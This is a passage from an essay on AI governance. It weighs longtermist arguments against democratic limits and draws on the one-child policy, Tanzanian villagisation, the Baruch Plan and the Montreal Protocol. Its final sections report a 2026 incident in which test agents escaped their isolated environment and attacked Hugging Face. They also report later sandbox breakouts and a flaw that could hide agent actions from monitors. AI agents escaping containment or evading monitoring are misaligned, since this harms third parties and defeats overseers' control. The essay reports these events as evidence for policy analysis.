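Slate argues that governments can nonetheless act legitimately on foresight, and bases a theory of how on the Talmud's discussion of preventing a civilisation-scale catastrophe. On any such theory, approval has to rest on something other than the disaster itself. One possibility is for a legislature to vote on a control beforehand, after a public debate about the forecast, and to record what evidence would count against the forecast. Forecasters who expect dangerous AI can usually name earlier signs they expect to see, such as rapid gains in what models can do or models that evade supervision during tests. If those signs didn't appear, citizens would have a reason to withdraw their consent without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happened.

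Prior consent works only if the government can explain the danger. Bostrom's imaginary government could not tell the public why it was closing physics departments, because the explanation would have revealed how to build the bomb. Citizens would have to trust officials both before and after the event. Howard Morland, who published an article on the secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, complained that the power of a few experts to put topics off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. The danger from superintelligence is easier to discuss in public. A legislature doesn't need to learn how to build such a machine to debate whether people would lose control of it, although some details of the research might have to stay secret.

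### Are future people's interests a reason to limit democracy?

Longtermists also base an argument for early control on the number of people still to come. Barrett and Schmidt report a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or about 10,000 for everyone alive today. They set out what they call the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument, which explains how such numbers could override other political values. Its premises are that consequences outweigh considerations such as justice and legitimacy when the stakes are very high, and that the stakes are very high whenever institutions affect the long-term future. Its conclusion is that consequences should largely decide which institutions to choose.

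Some philosophers reject the claim about stakes because they hold that it is neither good nor bad to bring more people into existence, or that small harms to many people cannot together outweigh a large harm to one. These views greatly weaken the case for preventing an extinction far in the future, but they have less effect on the case for preventing a danger to people already alive.

The argument also seems to show less about democracy than it first appears. If consequences should decide, we still have to find out which institutions have the best ones, and Barrett and Schmidt think the evidence mostly favours free and democratic institutions. People in free societies can notice that their values are mistaken and change them, and such societies are harder for a tyrant to capture permanently. Democracies also seem to fight fewer wars, especially with one another. The only systematic attempt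 they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Democracies also tend to be rich, so this correlation is weak evidence that elections make governments more far-sighted, but it doesn't support the idea that dictators plan better for the future.

Schmidt (2023) develops the part of the argument about freedom in a separate paper. *The Freedom of Future People* defines freedom as the options a person is actually able to pursue, and argues that anyone who values it now should also value it for people who come later. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against a climate law on similar grounds, because the law left too much of the reduction in emissions for later years, when the necessary restrictions would be much harsher. A restriction today can therefore protect freedom overall.

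This reasoning could justify too much, because if trillions of future people count, their freedom might outweigh that of the living in every case. Schmidt calls this the Swamping Objection. He replies that present and future people's freedoms rarely conflict so sharply. Institutions tend to persist, so people who give up their freedom now will probably leave their descendants less free. He notes that promises of a few years of dictatorship followed by a free society have not turned out well so far. Catastrophes also take away the freedom of people alive at the time, as the pandemic did, so measures to prevent them usually protect present and future people.

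Schmidt claims only that this holds for *most* measures against catastrophe, and a ban on publishing research looks like an exception unless the danger is near enough to threaten the researcher herself. His measure of freedom also gives less weight to unchecked power than Pettit's. A surveillance system that nobody has switched on removes no options yet, so on Schmidt's account it matters only because somebody may use it later. Still, his argument gives longtermists a good reason to prefer controls that later people can undo.

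### The Substitution Test

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari reject this attempt to reconcile longtermism with democracy. They argue that institutions designed for the far future need five features: permanence, irreversible decisions, rule by experts, protection from public pressure, and priority for future people over present ones. In their "Substitution Test," they replace a democracy's basic features with these, one by one, and ask whether the result is still a democracy.

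| What democracy has | What would replace it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials face voters at regular intervals | Permanent bodies | A council for future generations whose members may serve for life |
| Later majorities can reverse a decision | Entrenched decisions | AI safety rules that only a 90 per cent majority can change |
| Officials answer to the people they govern | Officials who speak for future people and are shielded from present ones | A board with a guaranteed budget that can overrule the majority |
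| The future remains open to debate | A path that experts have fixed | A panel of AI safety experts with binding authority over technology |

Gregory and Maheshwari compare the process to replacing the parts of a car. A car with a new engine is still the same car, but if someone also replaces the wheels, the steering and the frame, it becomes a different one. A country that had made all these changes could still hold elections, but voters would no longer control the decisions that mattered most. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that survival might be worth this loss, but they object to people who claim that nothing would be lost.

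The test is a good way to examine a specific proposal. It is less convincing against everyone who cares about the long term. Gregory and Maheshwari maintain that even a moderate concern for the far future requires all five features, but they accept that ordinary democracies already plan infrastructure and pay for research that will take decades. A legislature could likewise fund pandemic protection for thirty years while remaining free to stop. It might stop too soon, which is a drawback of democracy for longtermists, but that doesn't show that they must abolish it.

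They also hold democracy to a stricter standard than most real constitutions do. Germany's constitution places certain basic principles beyond amendment, and few people think this makes the country undemocratic. Such a restriction protects self-government, as the entrenched elections of a viatopia would, whereas a permanent rule about AI would stop voters from deciding a question themselves. The difference is less clear when extinction is possible, because a majority that allowed a fatal technology would also be deciding irreversibly for all future generations.

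Porter and Gibbons question democracy from the opposite side. They start from Rawls's *original position*, an imagined meeting where people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought the people at this meeting would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote for each person. He also thought they must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that led to extinction, so they would care a great deal about existential risk.

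People in the original position would also know that a single vote hardly ever changes a result, so most voters have little reason to study politics or correct their own biases. They would know that politicians who want to win the next election prefer benefits that voters can see soon. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always handles remote, unlikely and complicated dangers best, and conclude that people in the original position have a reason not to make it a requirement of justice. They recommend "political experimentalism", which would permit trials of at least some undemocratic systems.

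They do not, however, claim to know which political system would minimise existential risk, or even to know that democracy would not. They accept that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, might still require democracy. They also grant that existing democracies arguably do better than existing dictatorships, but reply that an untried system might do better still.

That possibility is a weak reason to take away anyone's vote. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that nobody can wait for an extinction to learn which system would have prevented it. A trial would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether officials made informed decisions about other long-term problems. Citizens who had lost the vote would have no peaceful way to end the trial if it went badly. A democracy can experiment at much lower risk by giving an expert body or a citizens' assembly a limited task that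 the legislature can take back. The complaint that voters are short-sighted is also weaker for AI than for an asteroid that may not come for a million years, because many voters expect to be alive when the danger from AI arrives.

### Acting on a disputed estimate

People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on some of the measures against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a heavy control removes 40 per cent of whatever extinction risk exists and adds 6 percentage points to the risk of lasting autocracy, as in the earlier example. A light control, perhaps a duty to report large training runs, removes 10 per cent of the extinction risk and adds 0.1 points to the autocracy risk. If lasting autocracy is half as bad as extinction, the added autocracy risk is as bad as 3 points of extinction risk under the heavy control and 0.05 points under the light one.

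| Extinction risk without controls | Net benefit of the heavy control | Net benefit of the light control |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.6 points | +0.05 points |
| 5% | −1 point | +0.45 points |
| 10% | +1 point | +0.95 points |
| 20% | +5 points | +1.95 points |

The light control is worth having for anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe above half a per cent, while the heavy one is worth having only for those who put it above 7.5 per cent. People whose estimates range from 1 to 20 per cent can therefore all support the light control. Those at the top of the range believe that a government that adopts only the light control leaves the risk 3 percentage points higher than it would be under the heavy one. They can reasonably keep arguing for more, but they need evidence that would persuade the others.

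A narrower case for preparing early also remains. Some preparations, such as training inspectors or working out how to test dangerous models, take years and give officials little power over anyone. Governments can begin these without settling how likely a catastrophe is. But a surveillance network creates a risk of abuse as soon as it is built, even if it is kept on standby, so a person who puts the danger at 1 per cent has good reason to oppose it.

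The arguments for overriding democracy depend much more on the estimate of the risk. Mittiga's emergency powers require a credible danger that nothing else can meet, so a serious dispute about the danger is also a dispute about whether the powers are legitimate. The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument has the same weakness when it relies on a small probability multiplied by an enormous number of future lives. Barrett and Schmidt compare saving a hundred people for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The long shot has ten times the expected value, but many people find it fanatical to let the hundred die. A government that acts on a 10 per cent risk of extinction isn't being fanatical, but the lower the true risk might be, the closer the argument comes to that example.

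Heavy control meant to prevent a catastrophe could lead to a lasting autocracy, which would also be irreversible and whose probability is just as uncertain. Assuming the worst when experts disagree, as some recommend, therefore doesn't settle whether governments should impose such control. Caution about both disasters is a reason to prefer measures that reduce one without adding much to the other, and to keep the courts, elections and free debate that would let people correct an estimate that was too high or too low. The body that estimates the danger should be separate from the agency that runs the control, and it should publish its reasons. Otherwise the agency could extend its own powers by raising its estimate.

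## What happened when a distant future justified control in the past?

In China around 1980, the people who forecast a disaster also designed the controls to prevent it. Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, began studying population after Mao Zedong's death, when military researchers were moving into civilian work. Susan Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how he reworked the ideas of the Club of Rome, a Western group whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* warned that population and industry would outgrow the earth's resources. He then persuaded China's leaders that limiting almost every couple to one child was the only solution. Greenhalgh's *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, whereas American media had presented it as the product of a repressive communist regime.

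### One child for each couple

Song projected that China's population would grow from about 1 billion to more than 3 billion by 2050 if women went on having three children each, according to *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017). Song's group also claimed to know the best population for China a century ahead. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that the group put it at 700 million or fewer by about 2080, which would require women to have closer to one child than two.

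Greenhalgh told the American radio programme Marketplace (2010) that Song used the same formulas for people as for missiles, although China had no reliable population data at the time. Unlike missiles, people change their behaviour, and Chinese couples had just done so. The average number of children per woman fell from almost six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. The government's "later, longer, fewer" campaign had required late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. That campaign was already coercive, with local officials keeping records of women's menstrual cycles and pressing those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions.

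The one-child policy went much further. In 1983 alone, Chinese clinics carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. A couple with an extra child might lose 10 to 20 per cent of their wages for 3 to 14 years, and the child might be shut out of state schools.

Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic of the plan, told officials in key meetings that many rural families found having only one child unthinkable. He proposed a limit of two, with late marriage and wide spacing. In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated that his proposal would have kept the population below the government's target of 1.2 billion for 2000. Liang lost the argument. Ordinary families had no legal way to refuse, but they resisted anyway, and in 1984 the government began letting rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

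Liang's alternative suggests that a milder policy would have met the target for 2000. It would not have brought the population down to 700 million by 2080, but that goal was justified only if Song was right about the optimal population. Song's projections may have justified the policy more than they caused it. Whyte and colleagues note that the leadership was considering a one-child rule in 1978 because it wanted income per person to grow faster.

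The Chinese government later said that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the claim to an official study from the late 1990s. The study drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between that line and the actual births, which came to 338 million. The extended line gave 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory programme, the average had by then fallen to 22. Officials afterwards raised the total and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with a decline that had mostly happened before it. If the average fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.75 in 1980 and 1.45 by 2015, the share of the fall that came before the policy is

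(5.8 − 2.75) ÷ (5.8 − 1.45) ≈ 70 per cent.

Goodkind used the same 16 countries as the critics and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculated that China would have had 520 million more people in 2015 if its birth rates had followed those countries', and he attributed 400 million of the difference to the one-child policy. Using Vietnam as the comparison instead, which had a milder two-child policy, he estimated that the whole programme since 1970 had reduced China's population by 360 million.

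To avoid choosing the comparison by hand, Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, had a computer weight other countries so that the combination resembled China before each policy in fertility, income, schooling and life expectancy. They then tracked this "synthetic China" over the following years. They found that the campaign of the 1970s had greatly reduced births, but that fertility and population would have followed a statistically very similar path without the one-child policy. Goodkind (2019) replied in a *Formal comment* that they had still chosen which characteristics to match, and that their choices made the effect look too small.

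The dispute is about how much economic growth alone would have lowered births. Whyte and colleagues think China's boom would have brought births down faster than in the 16 countries, which grew more slowly. Goodkind compares countries at similar incomes and finds that China reached very low fertility two or three decades early. Researchers still disagree after forty years of data on one of the most closely studied policies in the world.

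The government allowed more couples a second child in 2013 and ended the one-child limit in 2015. India TV's *China's population falls for fourth straight year, births plunge 17% in 2025* reports that the government raised the limit to three in 2021, and that by 2025 it was offering parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) per child and preparing to tax contraceptives. *The effect of gradually lifting the two-child policy on demographic changes* found that relaxing the limits raised the birth rate by an average of 1.16 per thousand between 2011 and 2020, but the gain shrank over time. In 2025 China had 7.92 million births and its population fell by 3.39 million, according to official figures in Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026). Births would be low today anyway if Whyte and colleagues are right about growth, but if Goodkind is right, the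 policy helped to produce a decline that its repeal has not reversed.

### Moving a country into villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, started from an ideal instead of a forecast. He called it *ujamaa*, or familyhood, and set out its programme in the Arusha Declaration of 1967. People scattered across the countryside would move into villages, farm together and rely on themselves, and the government could then bring them schools, clinics and water.

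At first people could decline to move. Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, studied Mtwara, a poor region in the south-east that had 333 of the mainland's 476 new villages by 1969. Many people who moved to these villages went only a short distance and kept working their old farms, especially their cashew trees. Sometimes officials registered an existing settlement as a new village.

In 1973 the government made the move compulsory, despite signs that people wanted small settlements close to their fields. Members of the ruling party's youth league and the militia forced people in Mtwara into settlements of at least 250 households. Summarist's *Compulsory Villagization in Tanzania*, a digest of a chapter by the political scientist James C. Scott, says the national campaign aimed to move at least 5 million people between 1973 and 1976.

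Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) treats the campaign as a leading example of high modernism, his term for excessive confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. He argues that when officials simplify a society in order to see and administer it, they discard the local knowledge that made it work. A farmer who has worked the same hillside for thirty years knows which corner floods, but that knowledge helps him little on a plot an official has assigned him ten kilometres away. Scott thinks such schemes become disasters when an authoritarian state can force them on people too weak to resist. He would therefore expect trouble even from planners who, like Nyerere, sincerely wanted to help.

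Lal objects that Scott treats ujamaa as just another project of a generic modern state, and so overlooks both its ideas and how villagers understood it. In 2008 she and a research assistant interviewed elderly people in three villages in Mtwara. One woman remembered that officials had forced people to move. Other women were glad to have neighbours who would help if a thief came, because many women had once lived alone on isolated farms for long periods while their husbands worked elsewhere. Many people recalled promises of government help that never came, and some accused village leaders of stealing it. One man remembered receiving only fertiliser, which nobody knew how to use.

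These memories are more than thirty years old, and Lal acknowledges that later hardship has influenced them. Free-market reforms from the 1980s made schooling and medicine expensive, so the 1970s may look better in retrospect. *Deconstructing Ujamaa* argues that a fair assessment would compare Nyerere's programme with those reforms, sponsored by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. This is reasonable, since a plan can fail and still do less harm than the one that replaces it. But neither work shows that the government needed to use force. The women who valued having neighbours had a reason to move voluntarily, and many people had done so before 1973.

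The result is harder to measure than a birth rate. Lal writes that the utopian policy had unravelled by the late 1970s. Some of the villages she visited had schools and clinics, and others were miles from either. The government gave up its plan for collective life, but people still lived where it had moved them.

### One authority for the atom

The forecast behind the Baruch Plan was largely correct. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years and that excessive secrecy could lead to an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

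*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines these years for lessons about AI. In March 1946 a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs in secret. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still have ordinary nuclear power stations, licensed by the authority. The authority would also spread its plants around the world so that no country would have an advantage if the system collapsed.

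Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher in June. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block it. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about the state of their research and about the size of their uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted both before deciding whether to make a deal.

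The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months, and making new ones would be a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues now suggest the same phrase for deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were each negotiating mainly to embarrass the other. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The commission was dissolved in 1952.

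Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, and Stalin was determined to have his own weapon. Many American officials also worried too little about an arms race they expected to win. One war plan assumed that the United States would probably remain the only nuclear power until 1956. The two countries together had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

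The same fear of the future led other people to argue for war. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot wanted Washington to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for the United States to threaten war. One listener recalled him arguing that America should strike first because a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. The government did not attack, partly because the public was tired of war and the military had few bombs and little idea where to drop them. The nuclear war Russell feared has not happened so far. This doesn't prove that his forecast was unreasonable, but a first strike to prevent it would probably have killed millions of people.

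Governments later agreed to much less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear material but does not own the world's mines. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, and five kept the ones they had. The first American and Soviet limits on long-range weapons followed in 1972. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says these agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that went further.

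The narrower institutions could learn from failure. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared, and in 1997 the agency adopted a stronger, voluntary inspection agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. These agreements were achievable, but nobody knows how much of the peace was due to luck. They also didn't prevent the arms race that Bush and Conant had warned about. The world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before falling to around 12,000.

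### Limits that tightened with the evidence

In 2014 *The Economist* ranked the one-child policy fourth among the measures that had done most to slow global warming. The ranking relied on the disputed count of births prevented. The Montreal Protocol ranked higher, although governments had created that treaty for a different purpose.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured such damage. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from more than 15 per cent in 1979 to less than 5 per cent in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted.

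Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. At first, rich countries only had to halve their production and use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and poorer countries had ten more years. As the evidence grew stronger, and companies found that they could make substitutes, members agreed in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. A fund set up in 1990 has helped poorer countries pay for the change.

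The treaty required members to review the science at least every four years. A two-thirds majority could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, even for members who had voted against. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. A country could leave on a year's notice once it had been bound for four years, but members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive.

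The treaty's members have ended about 99 per cent of their production and use of the chemicals. Its 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The ban has not ended, and nobody expects it to, because lifting it would bring back the problem. Exemptions let people with asthma keep using CFC inhalers until manufacturers had developed alternatives.

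The protocol's original preamble names the elimination of these chemicals as the "ultimate objective", to be pursued as scientific knowledge develops. Despite this long-term aim, the protocol fits the definition of an incremental institution better than that of a blueprint, because the halving agreed in 1987 did not commit anyone to a ban in 1996. If the ozone hole had turned out to have a natural cause, governments could have stopped at half.

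### What the designers could take back

| Case | Could evidence correct the forecast or plan? | Could those affected refuse? | Could people reverse the first step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-child policy | Slowly; leaders overruled early critics | Not legally, though resistance won exceptions | The law, yes; sterilisations, mostly no |
| Villagisation | Little sign of it before 1973 | Only before 1973 | Yes while it was voluntary; hardly after forced moves |
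| Baruch Plan | Never tested | Yes, and the Soviet Union did | For the United States, but not for the Soviet Union |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, through regular reviews | Yes, at a cost in trade | Largely |

When designers call a control temporary, they usually mean that they can reverse it, but its effects on the people subject to it can be permanent. The Chinese government could repeal its birth limits at any time, but repeal could not undo a woman's sterilisation in 1983. The United States could have abandoned the Baruch Plan halfway through, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back what the Americans had learned about the location of its uranium.

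Controls can also distort the evidence needed to judge them. In China, heavy fines gave parents a reason to hide children, and local officials who missed their birth targets could lose promotion or their jobs. Goodkind notes that both groups' incentives to conceal births made the statistics less reliable just when the leadership needed them. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists could detect banned emissions without anyone's permission, even if factory owners hid their accounts, because the gases spread around the world. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

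The power to refuse did not always lead to a good result. The Soviet Union used it to avoid a one-sided bargain, but it and the United States then built thousands of nuclear bombs. The Montreal Protocol did better because countries gained more by joining than by staying out, and because the sacrifice was small, since companies could replace one refrigerant with another. Limits on family size demand a larger sacrifice because a couple who want a second child will not accept a substitute.

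### Four cases are not a law of history

These comparisons suggest what to look for in a plan, but they can't show how often long-term plans fail. Scott chose his examples because they failed, as his subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, makes clear, and the Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked. With only three failures and one success to compare, some of the differences between them will be accidental.

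The differences also occur together. China and Tanzania each had one ruling party, which helps explain why critics lost, why people could not refuse and why harmful steps continued. Perhaps unchecked power caused most of the damage, and the distant goal mattered much less. India gives some support to this reading. It shared China's fear of population growth, and its government sterilised millions of people in 1976 and 1977 after suspending many civil liberties. Unlike in China, voters could remove the government, and the mass campaign stopped after it held an election and lost.

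Successful plans are also easy to miss, because writers tend to use the word "utopian" for plans that have already gone wrong. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox worldwide, a goal with a fixed end that no country could reach alone. It succeeded by 1980, although some health workers in South Asia vaccinated people by force. A historian looking for failed grand designs would leave it out, and such omissions make Popper's warning about large plans difficult to test against history.

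Zaidi and Dafoe treat the nuclear case as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to learn more from how people reasoned than from how things ended. Researchers disagree about the lesson of the case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they tend to draw cautionary conclusions from the Baruch Plan's failure, though some want to revive the idea of international control. Because the plan never took effect, it provides no evidence of how the authority it proposed would have treated the people under it.

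AI differs from all four subjects in ways that matter for control. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy relies on a well-defined set of techniques and on materials found only in certain places. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, that its risks are harder to see, and that a rival's progress is harder to verify. They also see no point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to its owner, whereas a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads. That would make a limit on AI harder to negotiate than the nuclear limits were.

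None of the four cases involved a technology that might act on its own. Governments spent five years tightening the limits on CFCs, from a halving to a ban with an earlier deadline, and the CFCs in the atmosphere did not react to the limits. An AI system able to deceive its overseers or copy itself might leave no time for such corrections. The Montreal Protocol's success depended on that time, so it is a weaker model for anyone who expects danger to arrive suddenly. That doesn't make the Chinese or Tanzanian methods any safer, since a government that fears a sudden danger can still be wrong about the forecast, and would have even less time to find out.

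## How well have step-by-step institutions for AI worked so far?

The governments that tightened the Montreal Protocol worked much as the political scientist Charles Lindblom had said officials usually do. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he wrote that officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one, and expect to return to the problem later. In the textbook method, they would rank their goals, list every policy that might achieve them, and choose the best. He thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem, because it takes more knowledge than any office has and because people often learn what they value only when they face a particular choice.

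Lindblom thought this method was usually better, partly because officials can often undo a small mistake before it does lasting harm, as Popper also argued. He added that people who disagree about ultimate aims can still agree on a policy, and that each agency tends to notice what the others neglect. But he conceded that officials may overlook an excellent policy because no chain of small steps leads to it. Gaus's reformers end up on one of the lower peaks for the same reason.

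### The case for small steps in AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as deeply as electricity did, but over decades, because firms and hospitals adopt new tools slowly even when the tools are good. Since nobody can foresee every danger, they want governments to focus on *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. For example, a hospital that keeps a spare copy of its records offline can recover whether a criminal, an AI system or a burst pipe destroyed the originals. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations, because everyone would then depend on those organizations never failing.

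People with very different forecasts can support resilience, which is useful when experts disagree. But it doesn't help against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover, so anyone who relies mainly on resilience is also relying on a forecast that such a disaster is unlikely. Companies have their own reasons to favour resilience. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's leaders compare AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made driving safer without stopping anyone from driving, an argument that also favours releasing their products widely.

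Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023, reaches a similar conclusion while taking superhuman AI more seriously. In *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* (2025), she uses the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between *dynamism*, in which people experiment, compete and criticise one another without a fixed destination, and *stasis*, in which somebody controls change. Toner objects that many AI safety plans rely on stasis, for instance by tightly limiting who may build powerful models. She asks people who fear AI to look for safeguards that leave room for experiment and criticism.

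In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy researcher Ball (2025) proposes a step-by-step institution for AI. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between arrangements built around a goal and those built around a process. He compares his scheme to the US Constitution, which sets out how to solve problems and settle disputes without specifying a goal. He thinks researchers understand AI models so poorly that they will have to deal with the dangers bit by bit, and he calls these "muddle through" problems.

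Under Ball's scheme, the government would authorise several private bodies to inspect AI developers, and each developer could choose one or stay out. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer in tort (the law of compensation for harm). The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so that people could compare the results. Ball would regulate whole firms, including models they use only internally, because legal definitions of a powerful model soon go out of date. Many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed them, because those models gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

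A developer has an incentive to pick the most lenient inspector. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a developer that dislikes them can decline to join. His proposal also trades an existing check, some victims' right to sue, for a new one. The protection from lawsuits covers only misuse by customers, so a company whose own systems attacked somebody during a test would remain liable.

Small steps are safer only if institutions notice problems, change in response, bind even powerful companies and stay open to challenge. An accident at OpenAI in 2026 tested all four conditions.

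### An attack during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment its engineers had meant to isolate from the internet. Hundreds of AI agents, programs in which a model acts on its own over many steps, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said no human had directed it.

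OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks while engineers improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back some larger runs for longer. These were for future versions of Astra, its newest model, and OpenAI restarted a large one on 28 August. Astra had played no part in the attack.

Engineers also built a test based on the accident. They gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, along with an opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of trials without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. If OpenAI ran 100, for example, a model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing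 them all. Among 700 agents, that rate would mean about 21 break-in attempts.

A test built around the last failure may also miss the next one. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before resuming on 1 October, the company set teams of agents to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said that no agent had found an easy way out that it could also hide from the company's monitors.

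In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

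OpenAI learned from its mistakes, as advocates of small steps would hope, and looked for others. But it decided for itself when it had learned enough to start again. Everyone had a second chance only because the damage was limited. Hugging Face survived, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion.

### Who noticed

OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleges in the complaint that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.

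Once people knew what to look for, they found more incidents. OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and by October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Bonta's office counts at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The first figure counts organisations and the second counts incidents, each of which can affect several organisations, but both suggest that the attack on Hugging Face was one of many failures.

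The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report such incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that companies have filed reports but that her officials lack an overall picture and have learned of some cases from the press. She adds that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report those cases until someone else notices them.

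The AI Office has opened other ways for information to reach it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build products on other companies' models. A panel of independent scientists, appointed in June 2026, can also warn the Office about dangers. Whistleblowers and customers may see problems that a developer misses or hides. But the Office has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to know how many will come forward. The Office also has little capacity to check what they report. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

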